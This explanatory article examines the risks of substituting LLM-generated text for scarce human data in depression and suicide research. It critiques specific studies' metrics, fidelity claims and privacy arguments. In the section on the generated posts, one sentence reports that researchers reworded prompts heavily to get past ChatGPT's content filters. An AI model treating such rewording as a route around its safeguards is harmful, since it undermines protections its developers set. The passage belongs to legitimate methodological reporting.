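# Risks of substituting LLM-generated synthetic data for scarce human data in sensitive health research

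## Scarce health data and generated text

In health research, synthetic text, also called generated text, is text that a large language model (LLM) writes in place of a patient or research participant. An LLM is a program trained on a very large body of writing to predict which words are likely to come next. It can write a forum post about depression, an answer to an interview question or a psychiatrist's note about a person who does not exist. The model that writes the text is called the generator.

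Researchers want generated text because human text is hard to get. They study depression and suicide partly through what people say and write, and they train software on the same material to detect who is at risk. The collections available to them are few, often small, and skewed towards some groups of people. A language model can write thousands of pages in an afternoon, but whether those pages can replace the missing human text is disputed.

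### Why human text is scarce

*Mental Health Disorder Detection Beyond Social Media* (Puspo, Bucur and colleagues, 2026) reports a literature search for collections of free text on mental disorders from sources other than social media. The search found 45, published between 2004 and 2025. Thirty-three cover depression or a closely related condition, and 11 cover suicide. One consists of 66 suicide notes, and another of 124 essays by college students. None of the English collections that anyone may download comes from a clinic.

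Privacy law is one reason health data are scarce. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally requires a person's informed consent and adds safeguards for health data, with an exception for scientific research under conditions that national authorities interpret. HIPAA, the American counterpart for medical records, also restricts sharing. Even with names removed, the GDPR still treats records as personal if a hospital keeps a key that links them to patients. *A Comprehensive Review of Datasets for Clinical Mental Health AI Systems* (Mandal, Adhikary and colleagues, 2025) lists 89 clinical datasets of every type, from speech recordings to brain scans, and more than half are private. Only five consist of text alone, and one of those is public.

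Preparing human data also takes work. Puspo and colleagues point to ethics reviews, repeated requests for permission and the training of annotators, who must read and label each text. Even tweets that were once public come with conditions. According to *Identifying Depression on Twitter* (2016), researchers who wanted the depression corpus from the 2015 CLPsych workshop, a meeting on computational linguistics and clinical psychology, had to sign a privacy agreement, keep the data secure and obtain an ethics board's approval.

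Cost matters as much as law, at least in social research. Rossi, Harrison and Shklovski (2024) observe in *The Problems of LLM-generated Data in Social Science Research* that people are expensive or complicated to engage, rather than scarce in the way that scans of a rare disease are. Generated text is cheap and probably escapes full ethics review. Depression research faces both scarcity and expense, since a study of diagnosed patients needs the patients and a clinician to diagnose them.

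Stigma reduces the available health data before researchers begin collecting it. People who fear what a diagnosis will do to their standing have reason to keep it private, so those who write about it openly are a self-selected group. The CLPsych corpus depends on this group, because researchers built it by searching Twitter for users who had posted a sentence such as "I have been diagnosed with" depression. A team of clinicians and computer scientists then read the matches to remove jokes and other false hits.

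Aguirre, Harrigian and Dredze (2021), in *Gender and Racial Fairness in Depression Research using Social Media*, examined who ends up in a corpus built this way. They used 475 depressed users and 475 controls from CLPsych, and 1,400 of each from a larger Twitter collection called Multitask. Neither dataset had race labels, because its creators had removed identifying details to protect users. The researchers therefore inferred race from the words in users' tweets with a classifier that was 82.3 percent accurate, and kept only its very confident predictions.

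To estimate the mix a representative corpus would have, the researchers adjusted the make-up of Twitter's American users by the rate of depression in each group, which two national surveys put almost twice as high among women as among men. Even compared with this adjusted mix, both corpora had too few men and too few Hispanic people, and the training portion of CLPsych contained no Hispanic men. The inferred labels are noisy, and the two surveys disagree on whether depression is more common among White Americans, but the shortage of Hispanic users appears with either survey's rates.

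The gap affected how well classifiers detected depression. Aguirre and colleagues trained classifiers on each corpus and scored them by F1, which falls with missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are neither. They pooled Black, Asian and Hispanic users because each group was so small. On CLPsych, the score was 0.77 for White women and 0.41 for women of color. On Multitask, it was 0.45 for men of color and at least 0.83 for everyone else. When the researchers trained on equal numbers from each group, error rates stayed higher for people of color. Some of the disparity therefore comes from how the classifiers process different people's language, and adding more text, human or generated, would not automatically remove it.

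These gaps have existed for decades. A 1985 US government report, cited in *Synthetic Data and Health Equity* (Gallon, 2024), found that national health data were limited or missing for Hispanic, Asian American and Native American people. Gallon attributes the problem, now called health data poverty, to recruitment from a narrow set of places and institutions, consent and privacy rules that limit the use of data from underrepresented communities, unequal access to digital services, and mistrust among people who see their data traded but little improvement in their health. Removing race and gender from records to protect patients' privacy also removes the information needed to check which groups are missing.

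### Two kinds of synthetic data

The term "synthetic data" was in use long before language models could write a convincing diary entry, and most of what statisticians know about it concerns other kinds of data. *Synthetic Data* (Jordon, Houssiau and colleagues, 2022), a report for the Royal Society, defines it broadly as data generated by a purpose-built model or algorithm to solve a data science task. The report traces the hope of using it in place of confidential records to the statisticians Donald Rubin and Roderick Little.

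In that older practice, a researcher fits a statistical model to a real dataset, such as the records of a patient cohort, and then draws artificial patients from the model. The model may be a chain of regressions or a neural network. *A primer on synthetic health data* (Bartell, Valentin and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the result with a mock cohort that has a genetic disease. Ordinary anonymization merges two gene variants into one category, which hides the fact that only one of them predicts the disease. The synthetic cohort keeps the variants separate and so preserves the predictor. But it also raises the share of patients with symptoms from 20 percent to 40 percent, an error that anyone with both datasets can see.

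Bartell and colleagues recommend judging such data on fidelity (how close the artificial records are to the originals), utility (whether an analysis of them gives the same result) and privacy (whether they expose a real patient). British bodies have released synthetic cancer and heart-disease records of this type. A University of Cambridge explainer lists expanding small datasets that include few people from minority groups as one use of synthetic data.

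To generate text, a researcher writes a prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a depressed Hispanic man of 40, and the model continues it. The inputs are a description of a person, a question and the model itself. An older practice, which Hou and Wang (2026) call disclosure synthesis in *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data*, starts instead with confidential records that have already been collected. Prompting has become the usual method in medicine. Rao, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined 59 biomedical studies in *A Scoping Review of Synthetic Data Generation by Language Models* and found that about three quarters relied on it.

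Researchers can also base generated text on real data, either by fine-tuning a model on real clinical notes, which means continuing its training on them, or by pasting a few real notes into the prompt and asking for more like them. In *How to DP-fy Your Data*, a guide to privacy-protecting synthesis, Ponomareva, Xu and colleagues (2025) class both approaches with the methods that use real data. They put prompting a general-purpose model without real data in a separate group, and warn that the quality of its output may be hard even to evaluate.

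Researchers can therefore infer little about generated text from good results with fitted models. A fidelity score for artificial patient records measures their distance from a table of real records, and a bare prompt includes no such table. The model's developer trained it on a corpus of text, but Rossi and colleagues stress that researchers usually cannot inspect that corpus. Nobody outside the company knows how many depressed Hispanic men wrote text in it, or how much of its text about them other people wrote. The developer also trained the model to predict the next piece of text, not to reproduce any population.

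The risks also differ. A model fitted to patient records may memorize a real patient and reveal them in the records it generates, and much of the technical literature is about preventing this. An interviewee invented by a language model is unlikely to expose anyone, but the answers may be wrong. Jordon and colleagues caution that data generated without access to real data will not support reliable conclusions about the real world. They had simulations in mind, such as artificial traders in a financial network, and their warning applies less clearly to language models, which have learned from an enormous amount of human writing.

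A model fitted to the CLPsych training data cannot learn how Hispanic men write, because the data includes none, but a general language model can be prompted to write as one. Most of the appeal of generated text is that it can represent such missing groups. However, it is hardest to check for the groups where researchers most want it, because they have the least human text from those groups to compare it with.

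### Supplementing, replacing and auditing

Suppose a researcher interviews 200 people with depression and asks each of them a question from a real patient survey: "Describe the biggest source of stress in your life at the moment." *Towards Algorithmic Fidelity* (Mori, Ignat and colleagues, 2024) reports the demographic mix of the 2,607 survey answers that included demographic data. If the 200 had the same mix, about 135 would be White, 21 Latino, 19 Asian and 17 Black. Seventeen answers are too few to show much about how stress varies among Black patients, so the researcher considers asking a language model for help.

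Supplementing means adding generated text to the human data and analyzing, or training software on, the mixture. Suppose the researcher generates 800 answers and adds them to the 200. Suppose also that 30 percent of patients would name money as their main stress, that 30 percent of the 200 did, and that the generator produces money worries 40 percent of the time. The mixture then gives

$$\frac{200 \times 0.30 + 800 \times 0.40}{1000} = 0.38.$$

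The human answers alone would have given an estimate of 30 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 24 to 36. If the researcher treats all 1,000 answers as equally good, the interval narrows to about 35 to 41 and excludes the true value. If the generator's rate had also been 30 percent, combining the answers would have added precision at almost no cost.

Replacing means using generated text where no human data are collected at all. The researcher skips the interviews, or reports on a group that none of the 200 belongs to, and the generator's error passes straight into the finding. Write $q$ for the share of generated answers that name money, $p$ for the true share and $m$ for the number of answers generated. If the answers are independent draws, the expected squared error is

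$$\frac{q(1-q)}{m} + (q-p)^2.$$

Generating more answers shrinks the first term but not the second. With the figures above, the typical error is about 11 percentage points for 100 answers and still 10 points for 10,000. Hou and Wang make the general point that repeated generation gives a more precise estimate of the model's behavior but does not reduce its difference from human behavior.

An audit tests the model against human answers. For example, a researcher gives the model 200 persona prompts, which tell it whom to speak as. Each prompt matches the background of one interviewee. If the generated patients name money more often than the real ones, the difference is a finding about the model, but conclusions about patients still rest on the 200 interviews.

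Published studies do not always fit these definitions. Rao and colleagues label 40 of their 59 studies as training on synthetic data alone and 15 as mixing it with real data, including one on predicting suicide and one on symptoms of depression. The other four aimed to protect privacy. Training on generated text alone comes close to replacing real data, but it matters greatly whether the team still tests the finished software on real patients.

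### Algorithmic fidelity

All three uses depend on how well the generator imitates the people it stands in for. *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022), a study of American political surveys, introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which a model, told to speak as a member of a group, reproduces the real distribution of that group's answers. The paper also proposed four criteria for algorithmic fidelity.

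The definition concerns distributions, so the model does not have to guess what any particular patient would say. If 30 percent of Latino patients name money and 25 percent name family, answers generated from Latino personas should divide in the same proportions and relate to other traits as they do among real patients. A generator that gave every persona the group's most common answer would produce plausible answers but have low fidelity. Fidelity is also a matter of degree and can vary by subject and group. Argyle and colleagues write that researchers must examine it for the domain and the people they mean to study, so a good result on voting would not establish fidelity on suicidal thoughts.

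Bartell and colleagues use "fidelity" to mean closeness to an original dataset that the researcher already has, whereas algorithmic fidelity means closeness to a population that the researcher knows only through the human answers collected so far.

Researchers take three positions on how to use generated health text. Some would use it to supplement human data, or to replace human data where none is available, provided the model's fidelity is high enough for the purpose. Others would generate it only to audit the model against human data. A third group would keep people in the research however good the imitation becomes, because a participant can refuse, object or tell the researcher that the question is wrong.

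## The case for supplementing or replacing human data

Most of the biomedical studies that Rao and colleagues reviewed used generated text to train software. In mental health research, that software is usually a classifier, which sorts texts into categories, such as posts by people who are thinking of suicide and posts by others. The case for generated text is strongest here, because text can be good enough to train a classifier without accurately describing patients.

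In the earlier example of 200 interviews, a generator that mentioned money too often gave a wrong estimate of how many patients worry about money. The same excess might not harm a classifier, because a classifier can often learn what separates one category from another even from examples in the wrong proportions. Researchers can also test the classifier on posts that real people wrote.

### What generated text offers

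Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman (2024), in *Socially Aware Synthetic Data Generation for Suicidal Ideation Detection*, argue that generated text eases four problems: scarce data, limited variety, risks to the writers' privacy, and the cost of labeling. Suicide research is the obvious test case because all four problems are severe in it.

Synthetic data saves a lot of labor. A researcher who asks a model for a suicidal post gets the text and its label together. Iglesias, Bello-Orgaz and colleagues (2026), in *Fidelity, Diversity, and Privacy*, generated about 2,800 short psychiatric reports in four and a half hours. They ran three models on two graphics cards in their own laboratory, so no record had to leave the building.

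Human labels can also be unreliable. *SynSym* (Kang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) cites PRIMATE, a collection of Reddit posts that crowd workers labeled for symptoms of depression. When a mental health professional relabeled part of it, agreement with the original labels was 0.09 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Generated text can also balance the categories in a dataset. D2S, a Twitter collection that Kang and colleagues used, has 527 posts for its most common symptom but only 46 for its rarest, too few for a classifier to learn how people express that symptom. A language model can generate a thousand more posts, and it can do the same for a rare diagnosis or a group of people missing from the real data.

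There is also an ethical argument for synthetic data. Collecting new human data on depression or suicide means asking more questions of people in distress, often the same people, because few patients volunteer. A team that develops its methods on generated text can later ask patients fewer and better questions.

### Generating posts about suicide

Ghanadian and colleagues first searched the psychology literature for factors that studies repeatedly link to suicidal thoughts and chose 14: depression, anxiety, hopelessness, anger, perfectionism, family issues, relationship problems, unemployment, financial crisis, education, bullying, the death of a loved one, immigration and racism. They listed these in a prompt that instructed the model to write a text on each topic at each level of risk. The prompt defined a suicidal text as one that would lead a reader to believe the person was at high risk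 of attempting suicide soon, and a non-suicidal text as one that gave no evidence of risk.

The researchers generated nine datasets of 395 to 646 posts each, using three models: GPT-3.5 Turbo (which ran ChatGPT at the time), Google's Flan-T5-XXL and a version of Meta's Llama 2. For comparison, some prompts left out the 14 factors and others included a few real posts as examples. Two people checked a tenth of the output and agreed with the model's label 89 percent of the time.

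The researchers used the University of Maryland Reddit Suicidality Dataset (UMD) as their benchmark. It contains posts by Reddit users whom annotators had rated at four levels of risk, which the researchers merged into two, suicidal and not suicidal. The training set had 561 users and the test set had 172, of whom 110 were labeled suicidal and 62 were not. The researchers trained two small language models, ALBERT and DistilBERT, as classifiers.

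They reported accuracy, the share of users the classifier gets right, and F1. F1 combines two quantities. Precision is the share of flagged users who really are suicidal, and recall is the share of suicidal users whom the classifier flags. With $TP$ for suicidal users it finds, $FN$ for those it misses and $FP$ for false alarms,

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

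F1 is low if either precision or recall is low. It gives no credit for the non-suicidal users whom a classifier correctly leaves alone.

Both classifiers reached an F1 of 0.82 and an accuracy of about 0.77 on the real test users when trained only on generated posts, pooled from the topic-guided output of all three models. These scores are consistent with a classifier that identifies about 91 of the 110 suicidal users, misses 19 and wrongly flags 21 others. The researchers then mixed increasing shares of the real training data into the GPT-3.5 posts.

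| Training data for ALBERT | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| All real training data (561 users) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Generated posts only, three models pooled | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| GPT-3.5 posts and 10% of the real data | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 posts and 20% of the real data | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| GPT-3.5 posts and 30% of the real data | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| None: always answer "suicidal" | 0.64 | 0.78 |

Ghanadian and colleagues conclude that a model trained on generated text plus 30 percent of the real data, about 168 users, can outperform one trained on the full real dataset. If so, a team could avoid more than two thirds of its labeling.

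An F1 of 0.82 establishes little by itself, because most of the test users are suicidal. A program that flags everyone has perfect recall, a precision of 0.64 and an F1 of 0.78 (last row of the table, calculated from the test set). Accuracy separates the classifiers better. By that measure, the classifier learned something from the generated posts, but less than from the real ones.

The comparison of 0.88 with 0.87 is also invalid, because the two numbers must be different kinds of F1 score. A classifier that is right about 87 percent of the time makes at most 23 errors on 172 users. Its F1 for the suicidal category would be at least 0.88, even if every error were a missed suicidal user. The 0.87 must therefore be another version of the score, perhaps an average over categories. The 0.82 and 0.88 must be scores for the suicidal category, since no average over both categories could be so far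 above the accuracy. When measured the same way, the classifier trained on all the real data did at least as well as the one trained on the mixture.

Matching the full dataset's performance with 168 labeled users would still be useful. But the study did not include a classifier trained on those 168 users alone, so it is unknown how much of the 0.88 comes from the generated posts.

Listing the psychological factors in the prompt helped some generators far more than others. It raised ALBERT's F1 from 0.49 to 0.78 with Llama 2's posts and from 0.54 to 0.64 with Flan-T5's. With GPT-3.5's posts, F1 was 0.79 either way, possibly because they already covered the same subjects without the list.

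Generated text also worked poorly for finer distinctions. ALBERT's F1 was 0.43 with posts that GPT-3.5 wrote for all four levels of risk, 0.27 when the prompt included real examples, and 0.87 with real data. One possible reason is that all four non-suicidal sample posts in the paper end in recovery or optimism, with a support group, a new job or successful couples therapy. Real Reddit users at low risk do not always end posts about their troubles hopefully, so a classifier that has learned to expect a hopeful ending may mistake ordinary unhappiness for suicide risk.

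### Topics that real posts neglect

In *Improving Suicidal Ideation Detection in Social Media Posts* (2025), Ghanadian, Nejadgholi and Al Osman checked three Reddit collections for missing topics. They listed 23 risk factors after reviewing 51 psychological studies, then searched for them with a topic model, software that groups texts by similarity, which they gave a few seed words for each factor. The first collection was UMD, the second covered 500 users whom psychiatrists had rated, and the third held about 2,050 posts that the researchers had gathered in 2021 from SuicideWatch, a Reddit forum for people with suicidal thoughts.

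Depression and anxiety were by far the most common factors. Seven factors matched no post in any collection, including immigration, stigma against sexual minorities and the death of a loved one. Racism matched 36 posts from 2021 and none in the other two collections. Some of these zeros probably come from the method. It is hard to believe that nobody in 2,050 posts on a suicide forum was grieving or angry, and a topic model can easily classify a post about grief as depression. The shortage of posts about racism and immigration is more plausible, and generated text could fill that kind of gap.

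Ghanadian and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write suicidal and non-suicidal posts on factors that their earlier dataset lacked, then combined the enlarged set of 748 posts with 30 percent of the UMD dataset. F1 rose from 0.87 to 0.91 on the real UMD test posts and from 0.70 to 0.90 on a test set of generated posts. They conclude that adding generated text can make detection fairer as well as more accurate.

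The paper provides no evidence of fairness. Its real-data scores are the same as in the 2024 study, so the comparison has the same flaw. Accuracy rose only from 0.87 to 0.88, a difference of about two people in a test set of 172. The larger gain was on generated posts, which shows only that training on GPT-3.5's posts about racism helps a classifier recognize other GPT-3.5 posts about racism. Few or none of the real test posts are about racism, and the paper doesn't report F1 by topic or user group.

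A pooled F1 can hide a serious failure in a small group. Suppose that 10 of the 110 suicidal test users belong to an ethnic minority, and the classifier finds 2 of them and 89 of the other 100. With 21 false alarms, its F1 is still 0.82, although it misses 8 of the 10 suicidal minority users. Aguirre and colleagues found gaps nearly as wide in depression classifiers trained on real tweets. To show that generated posts close such a gap, researchers would need real test posts from the minority group, labeled and scored separately.

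### Symptoms of depression

A bare label such as "suicidal" gives a clinician little information, and more recent work tries to identify individual symptoms. Kang and colleagues started from 14 symptoms of depression based on the DSM-5, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. They had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, break each symptom into an average of about 18 finer concepts. For sleep disturbance, these included trouble falling asleep and restless sleep.

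The model then wrote first-person sentences for each concept, half in clinical language and half in social media language. The researchers required the clinical half because the model otherwise replaced explicit terms with softened phrases such as "I wish to disappear". Next, it wrote posts that combined two to five symptoms, following patterns from clinical studies of which symptoms occur together. Finally, it rated how well each text expressed its symptoms, and the researchers discarded those with low ratings. This left 18,254 texts, with at least 1,186 for every symptom.

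Two psychiatrists rated how accurately a sample of 300 texts conveyed the intended symptoms, with averages of 4.99 and 5.00 out of 5. The texts therefore illustrate the symptoms correctly, but the ratings do not measure whether patients write that way. The researchers tested that indirectly by training a classifier, MentalBERT, and scoring it on three collections of real posts. PsySym contains short, direct Reddit posts, PRIMATE contains long Reddit narratives, and D2S contains brief tweets that are often figurative or sarcastic. The score is macro-F1, which averages the F1 scores for each symptom, so rare symptoms count as much as common ones.

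| Method | PsySym | PRIMATE | D2S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real posts from the same collection | 0.811 | 0.643 | 0.603 |
| Real posts from the other collections (best result) | 0.476 | 0.510 | 0.434 |
| Generated posts only | 0.778 | 0.557 | 0.518 |
| Generated posts, then real posts from the same collection | 0.830 | 0.650 | 0.614 |
| No training: GPT-4o labels the posts itself | 0.808 | 0.567 | 0.588 |

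The classifier trained only on generated posts scored lower than those trained on real posts on all three datasets, by 0.03 on PsySym and nearly 0.09 on the other two, though Kang and colleagues describe it as comparable. It also scored lower than GPT-4o, which had generated the classifier's training data. A hospital might still prefer the small classifier because it can run on the hospital's own computers, without sending patients' words to an outside company.

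The second row is the best evidence for replacing human data in this literature. A classifier trained on real posts from one site did badly on posts from another, with MentalBERT falling from 0.811 on PsySym to 0.380 on D2S. The usual test, on held-out posts from the same collection, does not reveal this weakness. The UMD scores come from that kind of test, and Ghanadian and colleagues warn that their classifier may do worse outside Reddit. A team that wants to classify posts on a new site but has no labeled examples from it may do better training on generated text than on real posts from elsewhere.

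However, two features of the design favored the generated text. Its list of symptoms and their descriptions came from PsySym, one of the test collections. The researchers had also kept figurative language out of the generated data, so before testing the generated-only classifier on D2S, they had a language model rewrite the real tweets in clearer, more clinical terms. The 0.518 is therefore a score on altered tweets, while the other classifiers were tested on the originals. Software monitoring a live site would have to handle sarcasm as people write it, unless it rewrote every post first.

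Adding real posts after the generated ones gave the best score on every collection. The first row used the same real posts without the generated ones, a control the 2024 suicide study lacked. The gain over that row is clear on PsySym, at 0.019, but the gains of 0.007 on PRIMATE and 0.011 on D2S are smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

### Psychiatric reports and questionnaires

Iglesias and colleagues worked with 25,803 real reports from the psychiatric emergency clinic of a Madrid hospital, a kind of record that researchers can rarely share. Most are very short, 48 characters on average, and each has one or more codes from ICD-10, the World Health Organization's classification of diseases. For each of 94 codes, the researchers prompted DeepSeek-R1, Qwen 3.5 and OpenBioLLM (a medical version of Llama 3) with ten real reports and asked for ten new ones, so each model wrote 940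 reports.

The researchers judged the results on fidelity, diversity and privacy. Fidelity meant closeness in meaning to the real reports, and all three models did about equally well on most measures. Diversity meant varied wording. On a measure of overlap between a model's own reports, Qwen 3.5 had the least (0.120) and OpenBioLLM the most (0.234). For privacy, the researchers measured the distance from each generated report to the nearest real one and counted the generated report as plagiarized if the distance was under 0.05.

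Iglesias and colleagues conclude from average distances of 0.186 to 0.232 that the reports preserve patients' confidentiality. An average cannot establish that, because a leak harms the individual patient whose report is copied. By the study's threshold, 2.3 percent of Qwen's reports were plagiarized, 6 percent of DeepSeek's and 10 percent of OpenBioLLM's, or roughly 22, 56 and 94 reports. Some matches may be harmless, since two doctors can write the same five-word diagnosis, but a team would have to inspect the close matches before publishing the reports. The privacy argument is much stronger when prompts contain no real records, although the generator then has less to imitate. The researchers have not yet trained a classifier on the reports, so the reports' usefulness is unknown.

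*Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data* (Jakobsen, Gautam and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to guide a model without showing it any patient data. The researchers' software looked up relevant passages in the DSM-5, ICD-10 or both and inserted them into the prompt. Mistral 7B, a small open model, then played a patient of a given age, sex and manner, and answered questionnaires on six anxiety disorders with scores from 0 to 4. The researchers compared the resulting table of scores with the answers of 564 real adults.

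The manuals usually narrowed the gap between generated and real answers, on a measure that is 0 for identical distributions. For generalized anxiety, the gap was 0.173 without a manual and 0.138 with ICD-10. But CTGAN, a neural network that the researchers had trained on the real answers, had a gap of 0.017. It had the smallest gap for all six disorders, and its lead was narrowest for panic disorder, at 0.059 against 0.082.

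Jakobsen and colleagues write that every version with a manual beat random answers on all measures, but their results include exceptions. For specific phobia, random answers reproduced the links between questions better than any version with a manual, with an error of 0.180 compared with 0.254 for the best of those versions. Where real answers exist, a model fitted to them is better. The manuals matter for teams without real answers, but those teams cannot tell whether their disorder is one of the exceptions.

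### When generated text does not help

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023) suggested in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification* that such mixed results arise because generated text works worse the more a task depends on personal interpretation. They had 54 crowd workers compare ten classification tasks in pairs to rank them by subjectivity. They trained one classifier on 3,000 examples per category written by GPT-3.5 Turbo and another on real data.

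For sorting news by topic, the most objective task, macro-F1 was 0.953 with real training data and 0.893 with generated data. For recognizing humor it fell from 0.970 to 0.560, and for sarcasm from 0.899 to 0.511, about what guessing would achieve. Including real examples in the generation prompt raised the score to 0.869 for humor but only to 0.636 for sarcasm. Even within a single task, classifiers trained on generated text did better on the items that human annotators agreed about.

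Judging suicide risk from a post requires interpretation, so the finding suggests that synthetic data would work less well in mental health research. However, GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and newer models may write better sarcasm. Kang and colleagues' results with the later GPT-4o loosely fit the pattern, since generated text came closest to real data on PsySym, where people name their symptoms directly. But they did not measure subjectivity, and their datasets also differ in length, site and label quality.

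Arcan and Niland (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Anxiety, Depression, and Stress Detection*, tested whether adding large amounts of synthetic text improves classifiers. They trained on 28,186 short excerpts from transcripts of clinical interviews and added between 10,000 and one million messages generated by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Classifiers trained on the real excerpts alone had an F1 of 0.792 for depression. All 11 mixtures of real and synthetic data scored lower, between 0.776 and 0.790.

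For stress, the real Reddit and Twitter posts alone gave 0.904, and the six mixtures gave 0.860 to 0.884. The two lowest scores came from mixtures that used a list of 43 stressful life events, in a prompt worded much like the one by Ghanadian and colleagues. The losses for depression were tiny, but a million extra messages did not improve F1.

The amount of human data may explain some of the difference between these studies. Arcan and Niland already had thousands of real training examples, whereas generated text can add the most where there are very few. Kang and colleagues found support for this when they extended their method to post-traumatic stress disorder, eating disorders and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, for which PsySym has few examples. Classifiers trained only on generated posts did well on these conditions, while those trained on the real posts struggled.

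## The case for auditing only

A classifier's good test score doesn't show what the generator assumes about depressed people. Mori and colleagues studied those assumptions directly by having OpenAI's GPT-3 write thousands of posts as depressed people of different races and genders, then comparing the posts with answers from real people. The two sets agreed on many points, but the researchers advise against adding the posts to human data and instead treat them as evidence about the model.

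### The generated posts

Each prompt for the HEADROOM dataset told GPT-3 to act like a person of a given race and gender who was feeling depressed, and to describe the main source of stress in that person's life. The researchers combined four races (Asian, African American, Hispanic and White) with two genders. They also specified whether the person was writing a blog post, posting on Reddit's depression forum or talking to a therapist, and GPT-3 gave more detailed answers with this context. They included the year 2020 or 2021 in the prompt to represent the COVID-19 pandemic, and left out the year to represent the time before it.

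This produced 3,120 posts, 390 for each of the eight groups. Of these, 720 were blog posts and 2,400 came from the other two situations. In one sample, the imagined writer is "struggling to make ends meet" and worries about money, family and safety. The researchers also tried ChatGPT, but because of its content filters they had to reword the prompt so heavily that this might have affected the results.

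### The human answers

The human answers came from OurDataHelps, a University of Maryland project. Participants filled in a depression questionnaire and answered an open question about the biggest source of stress in their lives and what they had done to deal with it. *Using Open-Ended Stressor Responses to Predict Depressive Symptoms across Demographics* (Aguirre, Dredze and Resnik, 2022) had already analyzed the 2,607 answers that came with demographic data.

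Women gave 71 percent of the answers and White people 68 percent. (A table in the HEADROOM paper swaps the women's and men's totals.) Participants completed about 3.3 surveys each on average, so the 2,607 answers probably came from around 800 people. At that rate, the 221 answers from Black participants would have come from fewer than 70 people.

The two datasets would differ somewhat even if GPT-3 were a perfect generator. Every HEADROOM persona is depressed. Mori and colleagues describe the human participants as patients diagnosed with depression and psychosis, but 39 percent of the human answers came with questionnaire scores that showed no depressive symptoms. The question for human participants also covered coping, which the published prompt omits, and this partly explains why words such as "therapist" and "yoga" appear in their answers.

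HEADROOM's full name also refers to "depression-triggering" stressors, which is more than the human data can support. The best classifier Aguirre and colleagues trained to detect depressive symptoms from the answers had a macro-F1 of 0.62 on test data, not far above guessing. People with and without depression often name similar worries.

### Comparing topics

The researchers compared the datasets in three ways, starting with a structural topic model. A topic model treats each document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of probabilities for words. In the model, a writer produces each word by picking a topic from the document's mixture and then a word from that topic. The software estimates the topics and mixtures that best explain the actual words.

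*Structural Topic Models for Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Roberts, Stewart and colleagues, 2014) describes a version in which the mixture also depends, through a regression, on facts about the writer. A researcher can use it to estimate, with a confidence interval, how much larger a share of their answers women devote to money than men do, for example. People still have to choose the number of topics and decide what each one means, and the software can produce different topics from different starting points.

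Mori and colleagues asked for 25 topics, as in the analysis of the human answers. Two annotators named the topics from their most frequent words, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.52, which researchers usually consider moderate. The topics from the human answers are even less certain, since the three annotators who named them had an agreement of 0.357.

The researchers discarded unclear topics and grouped the remaining 23 into 11 broad subjects. Seven also appeared in the human data: work, family, health, relationships, school, news and finances. The researchers counted eight matches because they compared finances and unemployment separately. The other four subjects, which had no counterpart among the human topics, were general stress, racism and police violence, immigration status, and the pandemic.

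### Measuring how similar the topics are

To measure the similarity of matched topics, the researchers used GloVe, which represents each word as a vector, a list of 300 numbers. Words that occur in similar contexts have similar vectors. The researchers averaged the vectors of each topic's keywords, which gave one vector $u$ for the human topic and one vector $v$ for GPT-3's. They then computed the cosine similarity,

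$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert},$$

which is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. The table lists the sample keywords that the paper gives for each topic. GPT-3's keywords are word stems, so "pressur" covers both "pressure" and "pressured".

| Topic | Human keywords | GPT-3 keywords | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finances | money, bills, pay, sleep, lack | job, struggl, find, make, end | 0.94 |
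| Relationships | day, stressed, relationship, tried, think | feel, thing, make, depress, like | 0.92 |
| Work | work, lot, hard, week, balance | job, stress, work, sourc, life | 0.90 |
| School | problems, friends, program, plans, dissertation | asian, succeed, expect, pressur, fall | 0.90 |
| Unemployment | job, new, finding, lost, looking | look, lost, time, get, month | 0.87 |
| Health | like, feel, surgery, found, productive | constant, feel, take, health, mental | 0.85 |
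| News and social media | help, people, social, use, avoid | like, climat, current, stress, polit | 0.84 |
| Family | family, focus, year, planning, friends | can, stress, deal, lot, person | 0.78 |

These scores look high, but two sets of random words score 0.75. The baseline is so high because averaging cancels out what is particular to each word. Suppose that each word's vector has a part common to all words, with squared length $c^2$, and a part of its own, with squared length $s^2$, that points in an unrelated direction. Two single words then have a similarity of $c^2/(c^2+s^2)$, while the averages of two lists of 30 words have a similarity of

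$$\frac{c^2}{c^2 + s^2/30}.$$

If $s^2$ is ten times $c^2$, two random words have a similarity of only 0.09, but two random lists have a similarity of 0.75.

The human and GPT-3 family topics, at 0.78, are therefore barely more similar than chance, and none of GPT-3's five sample keywords for the topic concerns a family. The relationship topics score 0.92, although GPT-3's keywords for them are just as general. Any two lists drawn from first-person writing about stress would probably score above random words, because people describe different worries in the same everyday vocabulary. A better baseline would be the similarity between topics that should not match, such as the human work topic and GPT-3's family topic, but the paper does not report this.

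The scores also pool all the groups. Mori and colleagues could not obtain the human keywords separately for each race and gender, so they could not compute a similarity score for groups such as Black women or Hispanic men. To assess algorithmic fidelity for each group, they had to compare their results with the published conclusions of other studies.

### Comparing word use

The last technique counts words using LIWC (Linguistic Inquiry and Word Count), a dictionary that assigns about 6,400 word stems to categories such as money, health and family. A word can belong to several categories, so "father" counts as male, family and social.

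The simplest way to compare two groups is by the ratio of their odds of using a category, but this ratio is unreliable for rare words. Monroe, Colaresi and Quinn (2008), in *Fightin' Words*, found that in US Senate speeches on abortion, the odds of using "April" were 7.4 times as high for Republicans as for Democrats, compared with 5.4 times for "baby" and its variants. Taken at face value, these ratios would make "April" the more partisan word. They therefore added counts from a background corpus to both groups, which shrinks the estimated differences for rare words, and divided the result by its uncertainty.

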